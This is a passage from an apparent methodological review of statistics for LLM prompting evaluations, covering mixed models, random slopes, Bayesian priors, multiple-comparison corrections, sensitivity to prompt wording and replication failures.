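The t-test on the five task means gave almost the same result, with a standard error of 1.81 and p = 0.22. Its variance of 3.26 already includes the task and residual contributions, and the mixed model adds only 0.09 for the choice of models. This addition is small because the four models gained similar amounts. If gains had varied as much between models as between tasks, the mixed model's standard error would have been about 2.7 points, and the t-test would have greatly understated the uncertainty for new models.

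The random-effects meta-analysis gave a lower task variance, 13.3, because it subtracted an assumed amount of variance from the choice of questions. The mixed model uses only the cell differences, so it cannot distinguish a task effect from a set of questions that happens to raise the gain for all four models. The uncertainty in the grand mean is similar under both methods.

### Raw scores and random slopes

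Researchers usually fit mixed models to the raw scores rather than the differences. Let x be 0 for the baseline and 1 for the new prompt. The equivalent model is

y = β<sub>0</sub> + A<sub>m</sub> + B<sub>t</sub> + C<sub>mt</sub> + x(μ + a<sub>m</sub> + b<sub>t</sub>) + ε

The capital letters are **random intercepts**. They allow some models to score higher than others, some tasks to be easier, and some models to be unusually good at particular tasks, all regardless of the prompt. The terms a<sub>m</sub> and b<sub>t</sub> are **random slopes**, which allow the effect of the prompt to vary by model and by task. In lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, the formula is

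`score ~ condition + (1 + condition | model) + (1 + condition | task) + (1 | model:task)`

where each 1 asks for an intercept and each `condition` inside the brackets asks for a slope.

Subtracting the baseline score from the new score in the same cell removes β<sub>0</sub> and all three intercepts. This leaves μ + a<sub>m</sub> + b<sub>t</sub> plus noise, which is the model for cell differences. Without the slopes a<sub>m</sub> and b<sub>t</sub>, only μ and independent noise would remain, and the analysis would be the t-test on 20 independent cells, with its standard error of 0.86 and p-value of 0.007. A paper that includes only random intercepts can therefore state correctly that it included random effects for model and task, and still have the same false precision as that t-test.

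*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* gives sample code with only random intercepts, and advises adding random slopes where the condition varies within a session or item. In a table of prompting results, the condition is the prompting method, which varies within every model and every task, so a claim meant to hold beyond the tested models and tasks needs random slopes for both.

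Per-model slopes can also reveal an effect that an average hides. *DEPART* examined whether models do worse in languages whose words their tokenizers split into many pieces. Model families differ in which languages they split badly, so the paper gave each model its own slope. The effects ran in opposite directions, and the average across all models was close to zero.

Testing whether a prompt works equally well on every model requires a random slope for the prompt, because a random intercept only captures differences in the models' overall levels. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) measured how far ten models judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. This bias was 0.188 higher with a plain prompt than with a step-by-step one (95% interval 0.158 to 0.219). The variance of the random intercept for models was 0.001, which the paper interprets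 as a sign that the effects were consistent across models. But a small intercept variance only indicates that the models had similar overall levels of bias, and step-by-step prompting could still have reduced the bias more in some models than in others.

*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) used a random effect for each combination of model and dataset to test how the layout of answer options affects models that read images. Labelling the options with capital letters instead of lowercase ones raised accuracy by 6 points, and using double brackets lowered it by 6 points. The random effect accounts for some models being stronger and some datasets being easier than others. To support a claim about new datasets, the analysis would also need to let the effect of capital letters vary between datasets.

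### What one formula can support

Gupta and Buryi (2026), in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, tested whether two models adapt their answers to users with conditions such as ADHD, autism and dyslexia. They combined 24 queries with four user profiles and three conditions: no system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation), a system prompt with the profile, and the profile plus instructions on how to adapt. This gave 576 answers, 192 per condition. For each outcome, they fitted

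`metric ~ condition + model + (1 | query)`

Answers were 38.8 tokens (words or parts of words) longer with the profile alone than with no system prompt, and 83.8 tokens longer with the profile and instructions. Both estimates have a standard error of 13.8 tokens, the value expected from 192 separate answers per condition if the residual standard deviation were about 135 tokens.

The query intercept and the model term cancel because every query and both models appear under every condition. The formula has no slope for queries, although the effect of the instructions probably varies between them. For example, Gupta and Buryi report that the instructions were most effective at stopping models from encouraging users to hide their traits when the query asked how to seem more "normal". If the effect of the profile alone on length varied between queries with a standard deviation of more than about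 60 tokens, the gain of 38.8 would not be significant for new queries. The gain of 83.8 would remain significant with a standard deviation of up to about 190.

The baseline has no system prompt, so a model receives the same input for every profile, and Gupta and Buryi set the models' randomness to zero. The 192 baseline answers therefore come from only 48 distinct inputs, each used four times. Counting them as 48 answers raises the standard error to roughly 22 tokens and reduces t for the profile alone from 2.8 to 1.8.

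The result for the full instructions is good evidence that they lengthen these two models' answers to queries of this kind. The result for the profile alone is much weaker evidence than its reported p-value of 0.005 suggests. Neither result provides a margin of error for other models, although Gupta and Buryi describe the two models as representatives of a larger class of behaviours. This is because the formula treats the models as fixed, and two models would be too few to estimate how much the effect varies between models.

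### A missing slope that reversed a ranking

Leaving out random slopes can change the estimate as well as its standard error. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, compared nine retrievers, which are programs that find documents relevant to a query. They used about 43,000 queries from 30 datasets and scored the top ten results of each search out of 100. Their mixed model had random intercepts for datasets and queries, but no random slope to let the gap between retrievers vary across datasets. The F statistics ranged from 676 to 3,143 for differences among retrievers, but were 2.67 for differences between task types and 2.33 for differences between document sources.

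The contrast arises from which intercepts cancel. All nine retrievers answer the same queries, so comparisons among them appear to have the precision of 43,000 queries. Each dataset has only one task type and one document source, so comparisons between types or sources must account for variation among the 30 datasets.

Nine of the datasets test search over material from online communities. A retriever called ReasonEmbed scored between 35.5 and 56.4 on them and averaged 44.0, but the mixed model estimated its average on such material at 4.5. A competitor, Qwen3, averaged 33.7, and the mixed model estimated 39.8. The mixed model therefore placed ReasonEmbed 35 points behind Qwen3, although it was about 10 points ahead on the nine datasets.

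The missing random slope accounts for the reversal. Without it, the model treats the gap between the two retrievers as the same on all nine datasets and estimates it by pooling their queries. One dataset, from the website Quora, supplies 10,000 of the 11,397 queries, and ReasonEmbed trailed by 40.5 points there. Weighting the nine gaps by their numbers of queries gives −35.3, the difference between 4.5 and 39.8. A random slope would have given the nine datasets nearly equal weights. Li and colleagues interpret the 4.5 as ReasonEmbed's greatest weakness, but ReasonEmbed scored at least 35.5 on every dataset.

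If a prompting study fits a mixed model to individual answers from benchmarks of very different sizes, the largest benchmark will dominate the estimated gain unless the formula includes a slope for tasks.

### The term that does the pairing

A mixed model can also have a standard error that is too large. Mandujano Reyes compares language models that answer the same questions, but his method works for prompts too. He writes the score of model m on question i as

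s<sub>im</sub> = μ + α<sub>m</sub> + δ<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>im</sub>

where α<sub>m</sub> is the fixed effect of the model, δ<sub>i</sub> measures how easy the question is for all models, and γ<sub>im</sub> is the residual. With two models, subtracting one score from the other removes δ<sub>i</sub>, and the result is the paired t-test. With more than two, a repeated-measures analysis of variance removes the same term for all of them at once. On his 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, six models differed with F = 4.45 (p = 0.0005) when the analysis included the question term and F = 2.90 (p = 0.013) when it did not.

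The questions came from 14 subjects, and Mandujano Reyes first fitted a mixed model with a random intercept for subject only. The standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 percentage points. Adding a random intercept for each question reduced it to 1.30, close to the paired test's 1.28. Leaving out the question intercept reduced precision as much as discarding about 31% of the questions. The subject intercept could not replace the question intercept because most of the variation in difficulty is between questions within a subject.

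Mandujano Reyes also connects the mixed model to Miller's clustered standard error. If questions in a cluster share a random effect with variance τ², any two of them have covariance τ². Summing this covariance over all pairs in all clusters gives the extra term in Miller's formula for a single model's score. The two methods agree if the correlation is equally strong in every cluster, so a discrepancy would suggest that its strength varies between clusters.

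The paper extends this claim to the clustered standard error of a difference between two models, but its formula does not support this. The formula's cluster effect is an intercept that both models share, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The fitted model therefore contains no clustering of differences, which is why its standard error of 0.0130 matches the one from the paired test without clustering. If one model or prompt is better at law and the other at physics, the formula needs a slope for each subject.

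### Right and wrong answers

The models so far treat scores as continuous, but a single answer is right or wrong. Mandujano Reyes advises treating a linear model of such scores as an approximation and checking it with a rank-based test or a logistic mixed model. The logistic version describes the log-odds of a right answer:

log[p/(1 − p)] = β<sub>0</sub> + intercepts for model, task and question + x(β + slopes for model and task)

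Predicted probabilities then stay between 0 and 1, and the analysis can use every answer without averaging. A cell with 1,000 questions automatically counts as more precise than one with 30.

The effect β is on the log-odds scale, which makes it harder to interpret than a gain in percentage points. If β is 0.5, a 50% chance of answering a question correctly rises to 62%, but a 90% chance rises only to 94%. The gain in overall accuracy is also smaller than the effect on a typical question, because many questions are so easy or so hard that their chance of a right answer barely changes. If question difficulty has a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, a β of 0.5 raises an overall accuracy of 50% to only about 58%. A paper should therefore convert its estimate into an average gain in points over a stated set of tasks.

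NIST recommends logistic mixed models as one way to analyse benchmarks, and applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks. Provided their assumptions hold, the mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to simple averages, but with narrower confidence intervals. They also estimate the difficulty of each question. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, the estimated difficulty for the 22 language models was only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned.

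The same analysis separates variation between questions from variation across repeated answers to the same question. Some of the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about a table of penguins and on judgements of logical arguments. On the penguin task, their scores varied more from question to question, but their answers to each question were more consistent. A researcher with a fixed budget would therefore gain more from adding new questions on the penguin task, while repeated runs would help comparatively more on the logic task.

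### Partial pooling

Random effects also improve estimates for single models and tasks. One way to estimate Model C's average gain is to use only its own mean, 3.6 points. Another is to assume that all models are alike and use the grand mean, 2.6. **Partial pooling** takes a weighted average of the two, with a weight on the model's own mean of

σ²<sub>model</sub> / (σ²<sub>model</sub> + σ²<sub>residual</sub>/5) = 0.37/(0.37 + 0.22) = 0.63

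Model C's estimate becomes 3.2 points. The estimates for Models B and D, which both had a mean of 2.0, rise to 2.2. This movement towards the average, called shrinkage, corrects for the likelihood that the highest of several noisy results is partly luck. Task means barely move, because the differences between tasks are large compared with the noise. The weight on each task's own mean is 0.98, so the estimate for arithmetic falls only from 9 to 8.9.

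Models with several such levels are also called hierarchical models, and many researchers fit them with Bayesian methods. The analyst specifies a prior distribution for each unknown quantity, which describes how plausible its possible values are before seeing the data. The software then combines the priors with the data to produce a posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability.

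*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting hierarchical models. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an estimated accuracy of 0.47 on 1,257 coding questions and 0.84 on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers would give an overall accuracy of about 0.78, but the hierarchical model put it midway between the two domains, as weighting them equally would.

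A second example used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for models that act with tools. Most tasks had success rates close to 0 or 1, which an ordinary logistic model describes badly. Luettgau and colleagues therefore gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a distribution shared by all tasks. They also let the effect of extra reasoning vary by language model and task difficulty. A prompting study should do the same for the effects of its conditions. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that when the amount of data changed, hierarchical models' estimates of the reasoning effect changed a quarter as much as those from a cluster bootstrap. Stable estimates are useful in small studies, but a strong prior also makes estimates stable, even if the prior is wrong.

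The HiBayES model for comparing two language models gives each its own domain effects, with no shared term for difficulty, so an analyst who simply replaced the language models with prompting conditions would lose the benefit of pairing. Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models as performing equally if one's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. A very small test produces a wide interval that can contain almost any narrow one, so this rule would make it easiest to declare two conditions equal when the evidence is weakest. A sounder method is to calculate the posterior for the difference and check whether it lies within a range of differences too small to matter.

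### Clusters that nobody has labelled

All of these models require specifying which observations belong together. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer the groups from the wording of the test items. They convert each item into an embedding and group items with similar embeddings, treating the number of groups as unknown. All items in a group share one success rate, and overall performance is the equally weighted average of the group rates. On four sets of attacks designed to make models misbehave, there were 1.3 to 5.6 times as many items as inferred groups. The method reduced errors in predicting held-out results by 4% to 73%.

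Grouping near-identical attacks can also change a comparison between models. One kind of attack succeeded in 31% of attempts on one small model and 21% on another. After grouping, the estimates were 26% and 24%, which suggests that much of the original gap came from large groups of near-identical attacks.

The 95% interval for the first model also narrowed, from 22–40% to 24–28%, although the analysis had found fewer independent items. This happens because the method estimates each group's success rate from 25 attempts per item and then averages over the groups it found. The interval therefore covers uncertainty about these groups but not the variation from which groups happen to be in the benchmark. To support a claim about new kinds of attack, the analysis would need to treat the group success rates as random effects with their own variance.

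### Zero variances, few models and strong priors

A mixed model's reliability depends on its variance estimates, which are very imprecise when there are few language models or tasks. In the invented table, the estimated standard deviation of the task effects is 4.0 points, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 11.6. For the four language models, the estimate is 0.6 points, with an interval from 0 to 2.8. If the standard deviation for language models were 2.8, the choice of models would matter a great deal, and the standard error of the grand mean would be about 2.3 points instead of 1.83.

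In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate recorded mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, using several prompts, and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. They used a model with crossed random effects to divide the error among its sources. The choice of prompt accounted for 2% of the variance (95% interval 0% to 58%), and the choice of language model accounted for 7% (2% to 18%). Hardy and Kim conclude that prompt choice has little effect and interpret the wide interval as a sign that prompts are brittle. A simpler explanation for the wide interval is that a few prompts provide little information about how much prompts vary, in which case the data do not rule out a large effect.

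Software sometimes estimates a variance as exactly zero, which statisticians call a singular fit. In the invented table, the estimated model variance would be zero if the mean square for models fell below the residual mean square of 1.1. Even if the true model variance were 0.37, nearly a quarter of repeated studies of this size would produce an estimate of zero. Mandujano Reyes simulated data with clusters and got zero for both variances, which reduced the fitted model to an ordinary regression with no clustering.

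A singular fit is most harmful when it removes the slope for tasks, because the analysis then treats cells as independent. Simplifying a model that will not converge, as is usually advised, has the same result if the analyst drops that slope. For a complete table, the t-test on task means is safer because it needs no separate estimate of the task variance. With three or four models, the analyst can treat them as fixed and limit the claim to those models.

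A Bayesian prior prevents variance estimates of exactly zero, but in a small study it can determine the result. The table below shows what the standard error of the grand mean would be if the analyst were certain of the standard deviation between tasks, with the other variances unchanged.

| Assumed standard deviation between tasks | Standard error | 95% interval for the mean gain |
|---|---|---|
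| 1 point | 0.59 | 1.4 to 3.8 |
| 2 points | 0.97 | 0.7 to 4.5 |
| 4 points | 1.83 | −1.0 to 6.2 |
| 8 points | 3.60 | −4.5 to 9.7 |

A prior that strongly favoured small differences between tasks would therefore turn an inconclusive result into a clear gain. In an example with two domains, Luettgau and colleagues used a prior that gives a 95% probability to a standard deviation between domains below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about 5 percentage points near 50% accuracy. The two domains differed by 37 percentage points. Each had thousands of answers, so the prior hardly affected the estimate for either domain. But two domains provide little information about how much domains vary in general, so the interval for overall performance depends heavily on the prior.

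Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior to check whether the prior implies reasonable results, and Llewellyn and colleagues repeated their analysis with different priors. A prompting study with five tasks should do both and report the intervals from at least one prior that allows large differences between tasks. Results from earlier papers on similar prompts would be a better basis for the prior than a software default.

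## Comparing several methods and several wordings

The analyses so far compare one prompting method with one baseline. Most papers test several methods, and every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. If seven useless methods each get an independent test at the 0.05 level, the chance that at least one looks significant, called the family-wise error rate, is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. Testing one method separately in every cell has the same effect. In a table of 20 cells, like the invented one, a useless method would produce one false positive on average, and at least one 64% of the time if the cells were independent.

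Tests that share data tend to produce false positives together, which usually lowers the chance of getting at least one. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good language models answering the same 400 questions and compared all six pairs, so each model took part in three comparisons. In 2,000 repetitions, at least one pair differed significantly 19.2% of the time, compared with 26.5% for six independent tests. The rate fell to 4.2% with a Bonferroni correction and to 5.2% with a single overall test of all four models. False positives also tend to occur together when several methods are compared with the same baseline, because an unlucky baseline makes every method look better.

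### Bonferroni, Holm and the false discovery rate

The **Bonferroni correction** divides the significance level by the number of tests. The chance of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of the separate tests' chances. Seven tests at 0.05/7, or 0.0071, therefore have a family-wise error rate of at most 5%, however strongly they depend on each other.

**Holm's method** gives the same guarantee and rejects at least as many null hypotheses:

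1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and reject only the null hypotheses that came before it.

To see why this works, suppose m of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first of them, at least m hypotheses are left, so the threshold is 0.05/m or lower. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the m true hypotheses to have a p-value below 0.05/m, which happens at most 5% of the time.

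The **false discovery rate** is the expected share of false positives among the rejected hypotheses. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it by comparing the k-th smallest of seven p-values with k × 0.05/7. It finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below this threshold, then rejects the hypotheses with the k smallest p-values. The procedure suits a researcher who is screening dozens of prompts for a follow-up study and can tolerate a few false positives. Controlling the family-wise error rate is better for a paper that recommends a particular method.

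The following table applies all three to the seven comparisons that Preet and colleagues made on models without built-in reasoning.

| Method | p, t-test | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five instructions to reason | < 0.000001 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 to 0.0167 | 0.0071 to 0.0357 |
| Prompt-Repeat | 0.017 | 0.0071 | 0.025 | 0.0429 |
| Self-Generate | 0.075 | 0.0071 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

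Bonferroni rejects five null hypotheses, while Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg reject the same five and a sixth, the one for Prompt-Repeat. A Bonferroni correction would justify the paper's description of Prompt-Repeat's loss as non-significant, but the paper doesn't mention one when it describes its tests.

The Wilcoxon p-values for the last two methods were 0.021 for Prompt-Repeat and 0.006 for Self-Generate. Only the Self-Generate result is significant after Bonferroni correction, but both are significant after Holm correction. Depending on the test and the correction, a researcher could therefore report significant harm from neither method, from either one alone, or from both. The gains from the five instructions to reason are significant under every combination.

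The result also depends on which tests belong to the family. If the family includes the seven comparisons on models with built-in reasoning, Holm's threshold for Prompt-Repeat drops to 0.05/8, or 0.00625, and the loss is no longer significant. There is no rule for choosing the family, but a sensible one contains all the tests that could have supported the paper's main claim, and the researcher should define it before seeing the results.

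Corrections often remove borderline findings. Of the 15 pairs of models that Mandujano Reyes compared on real questions, five differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, Alarifi and Alam (2026) had GPT-5.5 write programs for five tasks from prompts in nine styles, with nine runs per style. They tested each task separately and got p-values of 0.008, 0.012 and 0.029 on three of them. Only the first two remained significant after Holm's correction.

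A Bonferroni correction would have left only the p-value of 0.008 significant, and it came from a task scored on program speed. Alarifi and Alam treat that result as tentative. They timed the programs one style at a time on a fanless laptop, which may have slowed down as it heated up. Corrections for multiple testing don't fix a measurement problem like this, or p-values that are too small because the analysis treated dependent cells as independent.

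### One test for all the methods

An overall test starts from the null hypothesis that all conditions are equally good. **Repeated-measures analysis of variance** compares the variation between the conditions' averages with the variation left over:

F = MS<sub>condition</sub> / MS<sub>residual</sub>

The residual is what remains of each score after subtracting the average level of its cell and the average effect of its condition. With k conditions and n cells, F has k − 1 and (n − 1)(k − 1) degrees of freedom. The test assumes that the difference between two conditions has the same variance across cells for every pair of conditions. This assumption may not hold for prompting methods, since Self-Generate's gains over the baseline varied more than Prompt-Repeat's. The Greenhouse–Geisser correction allows for unequal variances by reducing the degrees of freedom.

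The **Friedman test** uses ranks instead. The researcher ranks the k conditions within each task or cell, averages each condition's ranks to get R̄<sub>j</sub>, and calculates

χ² = [12n / (k(k + 1))] × Σ<sub>j</sub> (R̄<sub>j</sub> − (k + 1)/2)²

If the conditions are equally good, all the average ranks should be close to (k + 1)/2, and χ² should be close to its degrees of freedom, k − 1.

Alarifi and Alam's published averages provide an example with nine styles and five tasks. Prompts that described the task as a competition against other solvers had the best average rank, 2.8. Prompts that told the model to plan the algorithm first averaged 3.1, and the worst style averaged 6.6. The squared distances from the expected rank of 5 add up to 13.46, so χ² = (60/90) × 13.46 = 9.0, with 8 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.34. Alarifi and Alam's separate tests found differences between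 styles within particular tasks. With tasks as the unit of analysis, there is little evidence that any style is better in general, although the test has low power with only five tasks.

A significant overall test shows only that at least two conditions differ. Requiring one before running uncorrected pairwise tests, as some researchers do, controls false positives only if all the conditions are equally good. In the comparison by Preet and colleagues, five methods clearly beat the baseline, so an overall test would almost certainly be significant. If two further methods had no effect, uncorrected tests of them would have up to a 10% chance of producing at least one false positive. Mandujano Reyes recommends following a significant overall test with corrected comparisons, and suggests Tukey's test for complete tables of independent questions and a correction such as Holm's for other designs.

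### Testing only the best method

If a researcher tries several methods and tests only the highest-scoring one against the baseline, the p-value doesn't account for the other attempts. If seven useless methods have independent errors, the best of them will show a significant gain 16% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single method chosen in advance.

Picking the best of several methods also inflates its measured gain. According to Messing, when K options are equally good, the expected inflation is the standard deviation of the error multiplied by the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, which is 1.35 for seven options. The t-test on the invented table's cells gave a standard error of 0.86 points, so the best of seven useless methods would appear to gain 1.2 points on average.

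Messing applies this to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Other researchers had documented that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 there and published only the best score. In Messing's sample of 4,676 comparisons, picking the best of 27 equally good variants would add about 56 points to the rating if one language model judged the answers with one prompt. Averaging over three judges and five wordings of the judging prompt reduced this to 32 points.

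Which prompt ranks best often depends on the sample of questions. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 prompts on five random samples of questions. For the Qwen model with 200 questions from MMLU, rankings from different samples had an average correlation of 0.86, yet four different prompts came first in the five samples. For Mistral, a different prompt came first in each sample. Bad prompts were easy to identify, but the good ones scored too close together to rank.

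Du and colleagues propose choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which is its mean score minus a multiple of its standard error. On held-out samples, the prompt chosen this way beat the one with the highest mean in 6 of 18 settings, tied in 8 and lost in 4. Most differences were small compared with the variation between samples, so this is weak evidence for the rule. A more reliable approach is to choose the method on one set of questions and test it on another. For a claim about new tasks, the second set has to come from different tasks.

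### One template per method

"Step-by-step prompting" can take many forms, but a paper usually tests one template, so the measured effect of the method includes any effect of that template's wording. Preet and colleagues used one published template per technique. The template for Self-Analogical came from work on mathematics, and they kept its mathematical wording for all ten datasets, including the medical ones. Alarifi and Alam acknowledge that, strictly, they compared particular prompts and not styles. On a task about graphs, two of their nine prompts included the fact that the graphs were random, which could help the solver regardless of style.

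*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier studies that established the problem. Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that subtle changes to a template could shift an open model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, and that a template's success on one model only weakly predicted its success on another. Mizrahi and colleagues found that rankings of models under different templates usually correlated only weakly to moderately, and they proposed averaging over many templates.

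Later studies have found the same pattern, with large differences between tasks. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reworded the prompts of language models that judge other models' answers. Human annotators had rated the wordings as largely equivalent, but on some of the more objective tasks, the rewording reversed the ranking of the graded models. With a fixed prompt, a judge's repeated scores had an agreement of 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Across wordings, the average agreement ranged from 0.26 for dialogue quality to 0.69 for whether the evidence supported an answer.

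Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, tested prompts for models that answer children's cognitive tests. They ran all 240 combinations of five models, six tasks and eight prompts. Average accuracy was 46.9% when the prompt asked for a bare letter and 45.7% when it asked for structured output. That small average difference is a poor guide to how a prompt affects a particular model. In separate tests on visual patterns, an expert prompt raised one model's accuracy by 12.7 points and lowered that of a smaller model from the same family by 20.3 points.

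The percentages imply a set of 79 questions, so the gain was ten questions and the loss was 16. If each model answered every question once, the loss would be significant under McNemar's test no matter how many questions both prompts got right. The gain would be significant only if the two prompts differed in correctness on at most 20 questions. The gain also came from the best of several configurations, so it is probably inflated.

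*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) found a similar lack of transfer with 58 prompts on six models. Prompts that worked well on one model were usually only weakly related to those that worked well on another, and the choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of prompt.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 15 models under three wordings. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between wordings, 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Models in the middle of the ranking changed places, but the top and bottom groups stayed apart. This is reassuring for choosing a model but less so for comparing prompting methods, because the differences between methods are also small. The eight models without built-in reasoning that Preet and colleagues tested scored between 35%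 and 64% under the baseline prompt. Fourteen percent of that range is 4 points, about the same as the gain from step-by-step prompting.

Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that rigid rules for reading answers cause much of it, and found that accuracy varied much less across paraphrases when a language model judged the answers. One of Messing's experiments supports this. Four wordings of a prompt for MMLU gave accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the estimated average. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off before the model gave one. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. But a language model used as a judge has its own prompt, which can introduce the instability that Subasic and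 colleagues measured.

### Wording as a random factor

Messing treats wording as a random factor. In applications to safety and political ideology, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included the choice of prompt and judge. Most of the difference came from the judges. In the safety data, differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, the interaction between wording and judge for 12.4%, and the main effect of wording for less than 0.5%. The correction could be much smaller when answers are scored against a key instead of by a judge.

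Intervals that ignore variation between judges and wordings become less reliable as the number of comparisons grows. In Messing's tests on Chatbot Arena, conventional 95% intervals from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, they contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that one judge and wording.

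To include wording in a mixed-effects model, a researcher runs each method with several templates and records a gain for every combination of model, task and wording. For one method, the lme4 formula is

`gain ~ 1 + (1 | model) + (1 | task) + (1 | model:task) + (1 | wording) + (1 | wording:model) + (1 | wording:task)`

The `wording` term covers templates that are better or worse everywhere, and the last two terms cover templates that suit particular models or tasks. With V wordings, the `wording` term adds σ²<sub>wording</sub>/V to the variance of the average gain. With only one wording, its effect shifts every cell equally, so we cannot separate it from the method's effect.

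Suppose the average gain in the invented table would vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points, and ignore the two interactions. The standard error of the average gain would then be:

| Number of wordings | For these models and tasks | For new models and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.14 | 2.71 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 2.04 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.94 |
| 30 | 0.85 | 1.87 |
| Unlimited | 0.77 | 1.83 |

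Five wordings remove most of the avoidable error for a claim about new tasks, and after that, adding tasks would help more. Ten or more wordings are still worthwhile for a claim about only these five tasks. The true standard deviation across wordings may be well below 2 points. Among the instructions that Preet and colleagues tested, three variants of "think step by step" had average gains within half a point of one another. Three related templates are too few to estimate the variation well, but their similar gains suggest that it can be small when results are averaged over many models and tasks.

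*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models kept producing new answers as the number of paraphrases rose to five. This confirms that a few paraphrases don't capture all the variation, but a cumulative count of distinct answers can never fall, so it doesn't show how many paraphrases are enough. The variance of the average gain is a better guide for choosing that number.

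The wordings also have to differ enough. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) combined three paraphrases of the instructions with ten layouts to make 30 prompts. This is a good sample if results depend mainly on the layout, but if they depend mainly on the instructions, it is closer to three independent wordings than to 30. Every version still has to remain the same method. Messing requires all wordings to keep the same task, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring.

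Testing more wordings does not have to multiply the number of model calls. A researcher can randomly assign a different template to each question and compare the result with the baseline on the same question. Maia Polo and colleagues estimate the whole distribution of scores over 100 templates. They test each template on a small, balanced share of the questions and fit a statistical model in which the chance of a right answer depends on the template's quality minus the question's difficulty. They then use the fitted model to predict the missing results. On MMLU, this method estimated the distribution accurately with as many model calls as running two templates in full.

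The baseline needs several wordings too. Every method is compared against it, so one badly worded baseline would raise every gain in the table, and testing more wordings of the new methods would not correct this.

### An attempt to replicate five techniques

For *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff tested six models on 750 questions in June 2024. They selected 150 questions by hand from each of five benchmarks to exclude faulty items.

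| Technique | Result |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | No average change (p = 0.8) |
| Expert role | Average gain of 1% (p = 0.21) |
| Emotional appeals, such as "This is very important to my career" | Average gain of 1% (p = 0.74) |
| Describing the user as very educated or very uneducated | Average loss of 1% in both cases (p = 0.20 and 0.27) |
| Repeating the question | Significant gains on two Llama 3 models only |

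The original paper on emotional appeals claimed a relative improvement of 115%. Vaugrante and colleagues found that this figure came from the best of 11 appeals. Averaged over all 11, the original results showed an improvement of 4.42% on the same group of tasks and 2.58% overall. In their replication, they picked one of the appeals at random for each question so that the result did not depend on a single wording.

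They appear to have used ordinary chi-square tests, which ignore the pairing of questions. Step-by-step prompting raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy on one benchmark by 8.67 points, or 13 questions, with p = 0.14. This would have been significant under McNemar's test if the two prompts disagreed on no more than about 37 of the 150 questions. Step-by-step prompting also lowered that model's accuracy on another benchmark by 11.33 points, with p of about 0.03, but six models and five benchmarks make 30 such tests, so one or two results like this would be expected by chance. The evidence for gains from repetition on the two Llama models is much stronger, with p-values of about 0.0003 and 0.00001, which would survive a Bonferroni correction for 30 tests.

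The baseline probably explains part of the failure to replicate step-by-step prompting. Vaugrante and colleagues let the models write freely before giving a final answer, and GPT-4o's baseline answers already averaged 531 characters. Preet and colleagues, whose baseline asked only for the answer, found that step-by-step prompting gained about four points on models without built-in reasoning and nothing on models with it. The results for expert roles and emotional appeals have held up better. In the Wharton lab's 2025 experiments, expert roles helped only one of six models, and threats and offers of money had small overall effects. The results of Leviathan and colleagues on repetition still conflict with those of Preet and colleagues.
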